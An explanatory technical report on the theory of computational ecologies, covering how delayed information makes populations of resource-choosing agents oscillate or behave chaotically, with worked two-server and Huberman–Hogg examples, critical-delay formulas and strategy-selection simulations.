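# Oscillation, chaos and instability in computational ecologies with delayed information

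## Computational ecologies and the problem of old information

A computational ecology is a large population of programs that share computing resources, such as processors, printers, servers or network links, and choose among them without a central controller. Each program picks the resource that looks best at the moment, and its choice changes the conditions the others face. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed a theory of such populations in the late 1980s. They found that even when each program chooses sensibly, the population can swing back and forth between resources indefinitely or move in irregular patterns. Much of this instability arises because the programs act on old information.

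### Origin of the idea

The theory grew out of a change in how people used computers. *The Ecology of Computation*, an essay by the PARC physicist Bernardo Huberman in *The Scientist*, describes the change as a move from closed to open systems. In a closed system, a central scheduler with information about the state of the whole machine tells each program when to run. In an open system, programs migrate from workstations to printers and servers as needed, without advance information about whether those machines are free. Huberman compared these programs to agents in a biological community.

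Huberman worked in PARC's Dynamics of Computation Group, whose members included Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart. In 1988 he edited *The Ecology of Computation*, a book with the same title as the essay. It collected articles that applied ecology, game theory, market mechanisms and evolutionary biology to open systems (Huberman, 1988). In one chapter, *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, an artificial intelligence program that revised its own rules of thumb, as ways to evolve systems more competent than anything people could design directly. Another chapter, *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988), founded the subject of this report. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), a paper on learning agents, credits that chapter with the first description of computational ecologies,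 Kephart and colleagues (1989) with checking its equation against simulations, and Hogg and Huberman (1991) with a general method for removing the instabilities.

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) chose the word "ecosystems" for these systems in *Spawn*, a paper from the same group about a market for idle computer time, because members of social and biological communities also make decisions using local, imperfect, delayed and conflicting information. Comparisons with economies later became equally common, and Huberman and Hogg (1995), in *Distributed Computation as an Economic System*, proposed economics as a source of methods for designing computer networks.

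### Four features of the agents

In this literature an agent is anything that makes its own choices among resources, whether a program, a person or a firm. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) defines the field as one in which agents choose autonomously, at different times, and using local information that can be uncertain and delayed.

Agents decide locally because a central controller could not decide for them quickly enough. In a large network, the relevant data are spread across many machines and change constantly. Waldspurger and colleagues argue that a central controller cannot gather enough of these data to plan in detail.

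Agents also decide at different times. In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman (1995) let each agent review its choice at random moments, at a fixed average rate called the reconsideration rate. At a rate of one per second, each agent reviews its choice once a second on average, but two agents almost never do so at the same instant. Synchronized decisions therefore can't explain why agents in the PARC models stampede from one resource to the other.

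An agent with imperfect knowledge misjudges a resource's payoff, which is what the agent gets from using it. The payoff usually falls as more agents use the resource. Youssefmir and Huberman model each agent's estimate as the true payoff plus a random error, and the typical size of that error is the uncertainty.

The last feature, delayed information, means that an agent sees the system as it was some time ago. This lag is called the information delay, written τ (tau). Better engineering shortens the delay but rarely eliminates it. An agent could ask every resource for its status before each request, but Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, point out that this multiplies message traffic by the number of servers and that the answers still take time to arrive. Resource owners may also prefer to keep their load figures private.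 Agents must then rely on their own past experience, reputation services or observation of other agents, all of which lag behind the system's current state.

These problems can arise without a conflict of interest. Hogg showed that limits on information are enough to cause social dilemmas, in which individual choices undermine a common good, even when one designer built the whole computational ecosystem for a single goal. Waldspurger and colleagues noted two differences from human society that make computational systems look more prone to instability. People differ greatly in their opinions and methods, which may steady human economies, whereas programs may be much more alike. Computers can also make decisions orders of magnitude faster than people.

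### Two servers and an old queue length

Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Efficiency through disinformation*, isolated the effect of delay in a model with two identical servers and N clients. In the simplest case, a client sends a request to one server, waits in its queue, receives the result and immediately sends another request. The unit of time is the time a server takes to process one request. A client joins whichever queue was shorter τ time units ago. It reads the queue lengths without error, so any problems that result come from the delay alone.

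Call the queue lengths N₁ and N₂, and suppose that neither queue is empty. In one unit of time each server finishes one request, so each queue loses one client. The two clients just served then choose again. Both see the same old queue lengths, so both join the same queue. That queue gains two clients and loses one, while the other simply loses one. The difference between the queues, A = N₁ − N₂, therefore changes by two in each unit of time. It falls if queue 1 was the longer one τ ago, and it rises if queue 2 was:

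dA/dt = −2 sign(A(t − τ))

Here sign(x) is +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The minus sign makes this a correcting response, since clients always move against the imbalance they see.

To solve the equation, start at a moment when the queues are equal and queue 1 is growing. The clients see the queues as they were τ earlier, when queue 1 was shorter, so they keep joining it for a further time τ. During that time A rises at a rate of 2, reaching 2τ. The clients then see that queue 1 has caught up and switch to queue 2, and A falls at the same rate. It reaches zero after another τ, but the clients again learn of the crossing τ late, so A continues down to −2τ before it turns and takes another τ to return to zero. A is therefore a triangle wave with amplitude 2τ and period 4τ.

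Metzler and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 100 clients and a delay of 5 processing times. The formula gives an amplitude of 10 and a period of 20, and the simulation agreed well with these values. If all 100 clients stand in one queue or the other, one cycle runs as follows.

| Time | Queue 1 | Queue 2 | Queues as clients see them | Clients now join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 45 and 55 | server 1 |
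| 5 | 55 | 45 | 50 and 50 | server 2 from now on |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 55 and 45 | server 2 |
| 15 | 45 | 55 | 50 and 50 | server 1 from now on |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 45 and 55 | server 1 |

The row for time 10 shows how the oscillation arises. The queues are level, but the clients still see a gap of ten and keep correcting for it. This overshoot happens because a delayed correction continues for the length of the delay after it is no longer needed, which creates the next imbalance. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, describe such swings as the collective effect of locally reasonable decisions in a system where no one is "in charge".

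Clients who use the information about queue lengths wait as long on average as a client who ignores it and tosses a coin. They join the longer queue during the climb from 0 to 10 and the shorter one during the fall from 10 to 0. The two phases last equally long and involve the same gaps, so the extra waiting in the first cancels the time saved in the second.

The number of clients does not appear in the solution. More clients make both queues longer but do not change the swing between them. The swing depends on the ratio of the delay to the processing time. If the servers become ten times as fast while the information stays just as old, the delay lasts ten times as many processing times, so the swing is ten times as large. The time a request spends travelling to the server has the same effect as extra delay, so Metzler and colleagues add the two.

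### Equilibrium, stability, oscillation and chaos

An equilibrium is a state that stays as it is if nothing disturbs it, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. In the two-server model, the equilibrium is the state in which both queues are equally long, so no client could gain by choosing the other server. This equilibrium is stable when τ = 0. If ten extra clients join server 1, everyone sees them immediately, the next clients go to server 2 until the queues are equal again, and the queues then stay within about one client of each other.

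With any positive delay, the equal state is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. Even a gap of one client makes the clients start correcting, and they correct for too long, so the gap grows to 2τ. A large gap shrinks instead. If A starts at 50 with a delay of 5, it falls to zero and then overshoots only to −10, because the overshoot depends on the delay, not on the size of the original gap. Instability here means that the system leaves its equilibrium and settles into a regular oscillation that does not die out, not that the gap grows without limit.

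This model is peculiar in that even the slightest delay upsets the balance, because all its clients choose the shorter queue even if it is shorter by only one. In the equations of Huberman and Hogg, which the next section sets out, errors in the agents' estimates weaken the response to small differences. The size of the swing also depends on the delay. With a delay of half a processing time, the predicted swing is one client, which nobody would notice.

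Chaos is irregular motion that arises from deterministic rules and in which tiny initial differences grow quickly. The triangle wave is not chaotic. Suppose two copies of the system have a delay of 5, and one starts with a long-standing gap of 10 and the other with a gap of 10.2. The second copy reaches zero a tenth of a time unit after the first and stays a tenth of a unit behind for ever. In a chaotic system, the difference between the copies would keep multiplying until it was as large as the swings themselves, and the state of one copy would no longer help predict the state of the other. The oscillation is therefore predictable over long periods, while chaos is predictable only over a short horizon. A single client that knew the period was 20 could work out the current queue lengths from those exactly 20 units old. Youssefmir and Huberman report that the PARC group's own equations can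 produce both kinds of motion once delays enter.

### When a server falls idle

As long as both servers are busy, the swing does not reduce total throughput, because each server finishes one request per unit of time however long its queue is. Throughput falls when the swing is large enough to empty a queue. With all N clients at the servers, the difference A cannot exceed N, so a server runs out of requests in each cycle if 2τ is greater than N. For 100 clients, this requires a delay of more than 50 processing times.

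Suppose the delay is 100. At time 0 each queue has 50 clients, and clients are still joining queue 1. At time 50 queue 2 is empty and all 100 clients are at server 1. Each client that server 1 serves then rejoins queue 1, which stays at 100 while server 2 is idle. At time 100 the clients learn that queue 1 overtook queue 2, and they switch. The queues are level again at time 150, and the same process begins with their roles reversed. The full cycle lasts 300 time units, which matches the general result of Metzler and colleagues, 2τ + N, and is shorter than the 400 that the triangle wave would take.

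Throughput is the number of requests that the two servers together finish per unit of time. In each half-cycle of 150 units, both servers work for 100 units and one works alone for 50. They finish 250 requests, or about 1.67 per unit of time, against 2 at full use, a loss of one sixth. In general, the throughput is 1 + 2N/(2τ + N). Metzler and colleagues print 1 + N/(2τ), which would give 1.5 in this example, a loss of a quarter. Their expression does not follow from the period and idle time they derive a few lines earlier, and since they report that simulations agreed well with the analysis, it is probably a slip. Both expressions equal 2 at the threshold, where 2τ = N, and both approach 1 as the delay grows and the servers in effect take turns.

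Klein and colleagues simulated a looser version of the same situation, with 20 clients that pause for random lengths of time between requests. Each request takes 20 ticks of the simulated clock to process, a message takes 20 ticks to arrive, and a client pauses for about 40. With current information, clients took an average of 160 ticks to complete a task, with a standard deviation of 4. When the information was 50 ticks old, the average stayed at 160 but the standard deviation rose to 7. When it was 100 ticks old, the average rose to 167 and the standard deviation to 8.

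The two-server formula predicts roughly this pattern. Each client takes 160 ticks for a request and then pauses for 40. It spends 120 of those 200 ticks at a server, so about 12 of the 20 clients are at the servers at any time. A delay of 50 ticks plus 20 of travel equals 3.5 processing times and gives a swing of 7, which is too small to empty a queue. A delay of 100 ticks plus the same travel equals 6 processing times and gives a swing of 12, just enough to empty one.

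Oscillation looks less harmful in systems with long queues than it is in general, as a second experiment by Klein and colleagues shows. They replaced the queues with two resources that work like cinemas. Each has 15 places, the first worth 15 points, the second 14, and so on, and nobody waits in line. When information was 100 ticks old, the average quality that clients obtained fell from 9.6 to 7.6, about a fifth, although they completed 331 requests in both cases. Quality fell because good seats stayed empty in one cinema while latecomers took bad seats in the other. If 20 people split evenly, their seats are worth 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.25 if they split 15 to 5.

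Oscillations and chaos arise here only if crowding makes a choice less rewarding. Klein and colleagues contrast this with night-clubbers who want to be wherever most people are. Their choices reinforce an imbalance, so they all end up in the same club.

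## A model of agents choosing with delayed information

Huberman and Hogg's 1988 model replaces the all-or-nothing response of the two-server clients with a graded one, in which only a small majority chooses the better option when payoffs differ slightly. It also works with any payoffs, not just waiting times. With a graded response, one can calculate how long the delay can be before the population starts to oscillate.

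### The equation

A large number of agents choose between two resources. Call the share of agents on resource 1 f, so that the share on resource 2 is 1 − f. Agents review their choices at the reconsideration rate α. During a short time Δt, a fraction αΔt of all agents review. A share f of these reviewers were using resource 1 beforehand, and a share ρ (rho) of them pick it now. The share on resource 1 therefore changes by αΔt(ρ − f), and dividing by Δt gives

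df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

The share always moves towards ρ. If ρ stayed fixed, the gap would shrink by about 63% in each period of 1/α, the average time between one agent's reviews.

The value of ρ depends on the payoffs. Resource 1 pays G₁(f) and resource 2 pays G₂(1 − f). An agent estimates both payoffs with independent random errors, which follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and picks the resource with the higher estimate. The difference between two such estimates has an error of √2 times σ, and the probability that resource 1 comes out ahead is

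ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)]

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half and the reviewers split evenly. When resource 1's payoff is higher by one σ, about 76% of reviewers pick it, and when it is higher by two σ, about 92% do. If σ is zero, all reviewers pick the resource with the higher payoff, however small the difference, as in the two-server model.

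Delay enters in one place, because at time t the agents compare the payoffs of time t − τ:

df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

This equation is deterministic, although every agent's reviews and errors are random. It treats ρ, the probability that a reviewing agent chooses resource 1, as the exact share of reviewers who do. That is accurate for a very large population, in which individual random variations average out. If 100 agents each choose resource 1 with probability 0.7, the share that does so typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.05. With 10,000 agents, the difference is about 0.005.

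### A worked example

Youssefmir and Huberman use the following payoffs, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25:

G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f²

G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f)

Resource 2 is purely competitive, since its payoff falls steadily as more agents use it. Resource 1 mixes cooperation and competition. Its payoff rises until about 66% of agents use it, as it might for a service that improves when people share it, and then falls.

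The difference between the two payoffs is 4f − 5.333f², which is zero at f = 0.75. At that point both resources give a payoff of 6.25, and agents who made no errors would stay there, since none could gain by moving. The average payoff across all agents is also highest at f = 0.75, so any loss in this example comes from errors and delays, not from a conflict between private and common interest.

With σ = 0.25, the share of reviewers using resource 1 cannot stay at 0.75. The payoffs are equal there, so reviewers would split evenly, but three quarters of them would have to choose resource 1 to keep its share constant. The share falls until resource 1's payoff is far enough above resource 2's to hold the share steady. This happens at f ≈ 0.70, where the payoffs are 6.29 for resource 1 and 6.10 for resource 2, and 70% of reviewers choose resource 1.

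Stability depends on how strongly ρ reacts when f changes near this point. This response slope, written ρ′, is about −3.4 here, so if the share on resource 1 rises by one percentage point, the share of reviewers who choose it falls by about 3.4 points. Most of this reaction comes from resource 2, because an agent that moves from resource 2 to resource 1 barely lowers the payoff on resource 1 but noticeably reduces the crowding on resource 2.

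### The critical delay

Small disturbances of an equilibrium evolve as e^(λt), where λ (lambda) is a number that satisfies the equation Youssefmir and Huberman give. For a single delay it reads

λ + α − αρ′e^(−λτ) = 0

In general λ is a complex number. Its real part gives the rate of growth, and its imaginary part gives the speed of oscillation. The equation has infinitely many solutions when τ is above zero, and the equilibrium is stable only if all of them have negative real parts.

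If the slope ρ′ is smaller than 1 in size, no delay can destabilise the population. If a solution λ had a real part of zero or more, λ + α would be at least α in size. But the other term, αρ′e^(−λτ), would be smaller than α, because ρ′ is less than 1 in size and the exponential is at most 1. The two terms could not cancel, so no such solution exists. Each review takes agents away from the overcrowded resource in proportion to the excess there, which corrects the imbalance whatever they believe. The agents then choose using old information, which may push the population the wrong way. When the slope is below 1 in size, this second effect is always weaker than the first.

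Now let the slope be negative and larger than 1 in size, and write it as −s. Without delay the equilibrium is still stable. As the delay grows, there comes a point at which a disturbance neither grows nor dies out but oscillates at a constant size. At that point λ = iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω (omega) is the speed of the oscillation. Putting this into the equation and separating real from imaginary parts gives two conditions:

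cos(ωτ) = −1/s

ω = αs sin(ωτ)

Together they imply that ω = α√(s² − 1), and the critical delay is

τ_c = arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1))

For s = 3.4 and α = 1 this is about 0.57, so the population in the example begins to oscillate once its information is older than a little over half the average time between reviews. Near the threshold, each oscillation takes about 1.9 times the average time between reviews, or 3.4 times the delay.

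Two features of the formula carry over to other payoffs. First, stability depends on α and τ only through their product, so if agents review their choices ten times as often, the critical delay is a tenth as long. This matters for markets in which AI agents reconsider very quickly. Second, a steeper response shortens the critical delay. As s grows, the critical delay shrinks towards zero and the period of the oscillation approaches four delays, as in the two-server model, where the clients' response is infinitely steep.

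### Uncertainty as a stabiliser

Larger errors make it harder for agents to tell the payoffs apart, so they react less when the payoffs change. Uncertainty therefore stabilises the system, and the formulas above give the amount needed for stability in the example. The table gives the results for α = 1. Its last column is the average payoff per agent at equilibrium.

| Uncertainty σ | Equilibrium share f | Response slope | Critical delay | Average payoff |
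|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | infinitely steep | 0 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −8.8 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | −3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | −0.99 | none | 6.16 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.70 | none | 6.13 |

At σ = 0.75, where the error is about 12% of the payoff, the slope drops just below 1 and the population is stable however old its information is. At σ = 1 the population is stable by a wider margin, but the equilibrium has moved from 0.75 to 0.62, closer to the even split that agents choosing at random would produce. Youssefmir and Huberman describe the same drift as uncertainty increases.

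Going from perfect information to σ = 1 lowers the average payoff by only 2%, from 6.25 to 6.13. A regular oscillation around 0.70 causes the same loss if the share swings between 0.53 and 0.87, so any larger swing is worse than the uncertainty that would prevent it. If the swings are smaller, or the information is fresh enough to keep the population steady anyway, the added uncertainty only lowers the payoff.

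Huberman and Glance's *Beliefs and Cooperation* applies the same equation to a group whose members decide whether to contribute to a common good. Its stability analysis and simulations both show that enough uncertainty stabilizes such a group at any delay, and that diversity among the members can also stabilize it. If people's beliefs vary around a common centre, the variation acts like additional error in everybody's estimates.

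All this depends on the agents making their errors independently. The large-population equation assumes that some agents' overestimates offset others' underestimates, and Huberman and Glance restrict their model in the same way. If all agents read the same faulty gauge, or run the same program on the same data, their errors do not cancel. Each agent may then be very unsure of the payoffs while the whole population still moves together, and the flattening in the table disappears.

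### From regular oscillation to chaos

Without a delay, this model can't oscillate. The direction in which f moves depends only on its present value, so a share that rises through 0.6 can never later fall through 0.6. With a delay, the direction also depends on where f was earlier, so predicting f requires its whole path over the last τ. A longer delay lets that path rise and fall more times, which allows more complicated motion.

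*Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* reports that the 1988 equation produces stability, oscillations that die out, oscillations that persist, and chaos. The paper's own model, in which pairs of learning programs play games against each other, goes through a similar sequence. In one game, oscillations died out with a delay of 100 time steps and persisted with a delay of 150, while chaos appeared only at much longer delays. Delay also complicates the motion in a quite different model, the economy that *Delayed information flow effect in economy systems. An ACP model study* simulates on a grid of 100 by 100 sites. Without delay, the concentration settled at one half everywhere. With a delay of two steps, it oscillated with a period of about 75 steps. Beyond a delay of four steps, a second period appeared alongside the first, and the pattern became more complex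 as the delay grew. A period so much longer than the delay suggests a different mechanism from overshoot, so the grid model supports the general tendency of delay to complicate the motion but not the details of the PARC equation.

The irregularity in Huberman and Hogg's equation comes from the shape of ρ. When the delay lasts many review times, nearly all agents review their choice while the information they see hardly changes, so the share using resource 1 ends up close to the value of ρ for the old state. In the worked example with σ = 0.25, a population that sees an even split finds resource 1 clearly better, and 97% of it moves there. One delay later, the agents see 97% on resource 1, find it badly overcrowded, and almost all leave. Another delay later, they see resource 1 empty. An empty resource 1 and a full resource 2 both have a payoff of 4, so the agents choose at random and split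 evenly again. The population therefore cycles through three states instead of alternating between two.

This happens because ρ first rises and then falls as more agents use resource 1. It is 0.5 when no agents use the resource, peaks at 0.98 when 37.5% do, and is almost zero when all do. ρ rises at first because part of resource 1's payoff increases as more agents use it. If both resources' payoffs always fell with crowding, ρ would fall throughout, and with a long delay the share of agents using resource 1 could only alternate between high and low.

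With shorter delays, the share passes through intermediate values instead of jumping from state to state, because the agents take about one review time to move. The response there rises and falls steeply. Near f = 0 a small difference in the share grows about 4.5-fold in the reviewers' response, and near 0.70 it grows 3.4-fold with its sign reversed. These steep stretches separate neighbouring paths, while the hump folds them back into the range between 0 and 1. Chaos usually arises from this combination of stretching and folding. Youssefmir and Huberman found that the example moves chaotically when nearly all agents use information that is 5 time units old, almost nine times the critical delay.

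*Beliefs and Cooperation* fits this account. Huberman and Glance distinguish two types of group members by how they expect others to react. Those with "bandwagon" expectations become ever more willing to contribute as more people contribute, and the equation for them produces neither oscillations nor chaos at any delay. Those with "opportunistic" expectations also become more willing at first, but when most people contribute, they expect a little free riding to go unnoticed and are tempted to stop. Their curve therefore has a hump, and with long delays they produce both oscillations and chaos.

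### What the simulations confirmed

An equation for averages might miss important behaviour in a finite group of agents. Kephart and colleagues tested this in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989) by simulating individual agents, each choosing between two limited resources using out-of-date information. The results agreed with the equation. Oscillations and chaos arose without any outside disturbance and lowered everyone's payoff.

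Comparing an equation with simulations is harder when the system oscillates. When the system is stable, averaging many simulation runs removes chance effects. Oscillating runs drift apart in timing because chance delays some and speeds up others. Eventually some runs are at a peak while others are in a trough, and their average is flat even though every run swings widely. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* credits Kephart and colleagues with this observation and recommends comparing each run with the theory, then averaging the degree of agreement. An engineer who averaged load figures over many days could similarly conclude that an oscillating system was calm.

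Huberman and Glance simulated ten opportunistic agents with a delay of one review time and a 1% chance that an agent's action has the opposite effect to the one intended. The number of contributors swung up and down, but less regularly than the equation predicts. The equation approximated larger groups better. More uncertainty made the swings smaller, until the equilibrium became stable and only random fluctuations remained. Near that boundary, chance variation and a weak instability look very similar from outside, and Huberman and Glance suggest only that it may be possible to separate randomness from chaos.

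### Metastable states

When a choice becomes more attractive as more agents make it, ρ rises with f and the slope is positive. By the same argument as for small slopes, an equilibrium with a positive slope below 1 is stable whatever the delay. If the slope is above 1, the equilibrium is unstable even with fresh information, and the population moves away from it in one direction or the other. A curve that rises steeply in the middle typically gives two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them. Small disturbances die out around both stable equilibria, but in the long run the population may be more likely to be at one of them. The other is then metastable, meaning the population stays there for a long time but not permanently.

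Ceccatto and Huberman (1989), in *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies*, showed that populations of programs remain in metastable states for so long that these states are stable for practical purposes. When a population finally leaves such a state, it does so extremely fast. They compared this pattern with theories of evolution in which long periods of stasis end in sudden change.

The reason is that a single agent who leaves a metastable state loses by it and soon returns. The population escapes only if enough agents misjudge their payoffs at about the same time to carry it past the unstable equilibrium. Huberman and Glance give the average waiting time as

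t = constant × e^(nh/σ)

where n is the number of agents, σ is the uncertainty and h measures the height of the barrier, meaning how strongly the agents' responses pull the population back on its way to the unstable point. The number of agents stands in the exponent. If ten agents took 100 times the constant to escape, twenty agents facing the same barrier would take 10,000 times the constant. In practice h also changes with the size of the group, so estimates of this kind are rough. The escape itself takes a time that grows only with the logarithm of n, because each agent that moves makes moving more attractive to the others.

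In one of Huberman and Glance's simulations, two groups of six cooperating members merge into a group of twelve. Each member of the larger group benefits less from their own contribution, and cooperation becomes metastable. It lasted for almost 4,000 time steps, then collapsed suddenly into general free riding, from which the group would almost never recover. In this run, an action had a 7% chance of producing the opposite of its intended effect. Raising that chance to 9% lowered the barrier to collapse by 21% and shortened the wait to hundreds of steps. In this model, uncertainty stabilizes a population that overreacts to crowding, but it helps a population that rewards imitation leave its current state, for better or worse.

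In this literature, "optimal" describes the most probable state, which need not be the best one for the agents. In the merged group, each member would earn 1.5 if everyone contributed without error and nothing if nobody contributed, yet free riding is the "optimal" state.

Delay and metastability can also occur together. A group of ten opportunistic members flipped between two kinds of behaviour when the delay was four review times and the chance of error was 10%. For long periods almost nobody contributed, and then contributions fluctuated chaotically for a while before collapsing again. Huberman and Glance point out that averages over time are misleading in such a case, because a short observation shows only one kind of behaviour.

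### Agents that predict

If old information causes the trouble, agents could try to estimate the present state from it. A single agent can benefit from this, as a single client could in the two-server model. Prediction becomes difficult when many agents do it, because acting on their predictions changes the behaviour they are trying to predict.

The simplest way for agents to predict the current share is to extend the latest trend. Suppose that all agents see the share and its rate of change as they were τ ago, and assume that the rate has stayed the same since. In the worked example, this rule lowers the critical delay from 0.57 to 0.28, so the population is less stable than it was without prediction. The rule multiplies the rate of change by the delay, so it exaggerates fast oscillations most. If agents add only a fifth of the trend, the critical delay is about 0.63, slightly better than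 if they ignore the trend.

An agent that knew the payoffs, the reconsideration rate and every other agent's rule could instead use the equation to calculate what the others have done since its information was current. In a very large population this calculation would be exact. If every agent made it, the delay would have no effect, and any equilibrium with a negative slope would be stable. The calculation fails if an agent is wrong about how the others choose, for example if each one assumes that it alone is predicting.

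Kephart, Hogg and Huberman examined two approaches to prediction in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990). Their "technical analysts" extrapolate from the system's past behaviour, so they respond to what actually happens but don't account for their own effect on it. Their "system analysts" use a model of the other agents. They performed extremely well when the model was very accurate but could perform very badly when it was only slightly wrong. The most successful predictors combined the two approaches, using a model of the other agents and correcting it as they observed the system. Prediction therefore helps if it is accurate about the other predictors as well as the resources, which is hardest in an open system, where no one knows which programs are running.

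### What the model leaves out

The equation describes average behaviour, so it leaves out the random fluctuations of a finite group and the rare escapes from metastable states. Huberman and Glance add that the stability analysis determines whether an equilibrium is stable but not what happens once it is unstable. Finding the size and shape of the swings requires solving the full equation numerically or running a simulation. These limitations are minor for a population of thousands when the question is whether a given delay is too long. They become serious in a system that has ten participants or must run for years without a sudden collapse.

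The model also gives every agent the same payoffs, delay, reconsideration rate and way of choosing. Treating variety as extra uncertainty can represent agents whose opinions scatter around a common centre, but not a population in which some agents have much fresher information than others, or in which agents change their methods when these do badly. Hogg and Huberman modelled the second case in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), where agents also switch between strategies.

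The payoffs in the example are chosen rather than measured. The coefficient 5.333 puts the point of equal payoffs at three quarters. The formula for the critical delay would hold for other payoffs, since they enter it only through the slope of ρ at equilibrium. Many of the example's other results do depend on the choice. Suppose that both resources paid 7 minus three times their share of agents. The equilibrium would then be an even split at any level of uncertainty, and errors would stabilise the system without lowering the average payoff. The critical delay at σ = 0.25 would drop to 0.26, because the response would be twice as steep. The three-stage cycle would also disappear, since ρ would no longer have a hump. To apply the model to a real system, one would have to measure how payoffs there change with use, particularly near the equilibrium, where the slope determines how long the delay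 can be before the system becomes unstable.

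## Simulations of reward-based selection and diversity of strategies

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, Hogg and Huberman let agents switch between strategies for obtaining and using information about the resources. Strategies that earned higher rewards gained users at the expense of the others. This reward-based selection stabilized a chaotic population without a central controller. Later simulations showed that this stability is less secure than it first appeared, and that some kinds of reward reduce the diversity that keeps a population stable.

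### Selecting strategies by what they earn

The simplest strategies differ only in their delay. Older information can be better, because in a regular oscillation, information exactly one period old is as good as current information.

Each agent now has both a resource and a strategy, and reviews them separately. It reviews its resource at the rate α, as before, using its current strategy. At other random moments, which occur at an average rate γ (gamma), it reviews its strategy and keeps its resource for the time being. The probability that it picks strategy s is that strategy's share of the total payoff:

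ηₛ = (f₁ₛG₁ + f₂ₛG₂) / (f₁G₁ + f₂G₂)

Here f₁ₛ is the share of all agents that use both resource 1 and strategy s, and f₁ is the share that use resource 1 with any strategy. The numerator is what the users of strategy s earn together, and the denominator is what everybody earns. If mₛ is the share of agents using strategy s, the strategy mix changes according to

dmₛ/dt = −γ(mₛ − ηₛ)

Suppose that resource 1 currently has a payoff of 6 and resource 2 has a payoff of 4. Strategy A has 80% of the agents, split evenly between the resources, so its users receive 5 on average. Strategy B has the other 20%, with 90% of them on resource 1, so they receive 5.8 on average. Strategy B's users together receive 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.16 of a total of 5.16, or 22.5%. Since 22.5% of reviewing agents choose B but only 20% use it, B grows, at first by 2.5 percentage points per time unit if γ = 1.

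The equation can also be written as dmₛ/dt = γmₛ(wₛ − w)/w, where wₛ is the average payoff of the users of strategy s and w is the average for all agents. This is a form of the replicator equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how types with above-average success spread through a population. Under this equation, a strategy with no users can never come back, because nobody earns anything with it, and selection stops when all strategies earn the same.

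The agents don't need to know the total payoff. Youssefmir and Huberman suggest that they might watch a few other agents and copy a successful one, or keep records of how well each strategy has worked. Any such procedure should shift agents towards strategies that perform well.

To demonstrate the mechanism, Youssefmir and Huberman used the payoffs from the previous section's worked example, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. Agents could choose among 100 strategies with delays spread evenly from 5 to 45, and they reviewed their choice of strategy as often as their choice of resource (γ = 1). At the start, 99% of agents used the shortest delay, 5, which makes the population move chaotically. The other 99 strategies shared the remaining 1%. After some irregular swings, the share of agents on resource 1 settled at a constant value. The effects of later sudden disturbances also died out.

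*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* describes the change as a series of bifurcations, points where the type of motion changes, for example from chaos to a regular cycle. It also calculates the minimum diversity a population needs for stability.

### Why a mixture of delays is steadier

Every delay from 5 to 45 is far above the critical delay of about 0.57 for this example, so a population that used any one of these strategies alone would be unstable. The mixture can be stable because the agents no longer react together. Suppose the share on resource 1 swings with a period of 10. Agents with a delay of 10 see a state that matches the present one, while agents with a delay of 5 see the opposite state. When resource 1 is overcrowded, the first group leaves it and the second group joins it. If the groups are equally large, their responses cancel.

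For a mixture of delays, the condition for the growth rate λ of a small disturbance becomes

λ + α − αρ′ Σ mₛe^(−λτₛ) = 0

where the sum runs over all strategies. For a steady oscillation, each term of the sum is like an arrow whose length is the strategy's share and whose direction depends on its delay. If all agents have the same delay, the arrows line up and their total length is 1. If the delays differ, the arrows point in different directions and the total is shorter. The mixture therefore acts like a weaker response slope.

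Two delays may not be enough for stability, because their effects cancel well for some periods of oscillation and badly for others. If half the agents had a delay of 5 and half a delay of 10, the effective slope would still be about −2 for an oscillation with a period of about 17, and the swings would grow. With an even spread over all 100 delays, the oscillation most prone to grow has a period of about 52, and the spread reduces the slope for it from −3.4 to about −0.9, which is just small enough for stability. The even mixture would become unstable if the original slope were steeper than about −3.8.

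A group with current information helps in a more direct way. Let a share p of the agents have no delay, let the others have any delays at all, and write the slope as −s. The current agents add their correction, of strength sp, to the natural correction of strength 1 that comes from agents leaving an overcrowded resource when they review. The delayed agents can push the wrong way with a strength of at most s(1 − p). The population is stable whatever their delays if 1 + sp is greater than s(1 − p), which means

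p > (s − 1) / 2s

The informed group must make up about 35% of agents when s = 3.4, and 44% when s = 8.8, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.1. The required share never exceeds one half, however sharply agents react. A smaller group may be enough when the delayed agents have different delays, because their effects partly cancel out.

Reward-based selection finds mixtures of strategies that stabilize the system because instability makes some strategies more rewarding than others. While the population oscillates, agents whose delay happens to match the rhythm use the better resource more often, so their strategy spreads. As it spreads, its users dampen the oscillations, which shrinks their advantage. The advantage disappears at equilibrium because agents then see a constant state and respond in the same way, whatever their delay. For example, if 70% of each strategy's users are on resource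 1, every strategy gets the same average reward, even though resource 1 gives slightly more than resource 2.

A weakness of the formula is that it leaves out the resources needed to gather information. If gathering fresh information reduced rewards, the agents that used it would earn slightly less than the others while the population was stable. The same selection process would then drive them out until instability returned and made fresh information worth gathering again.

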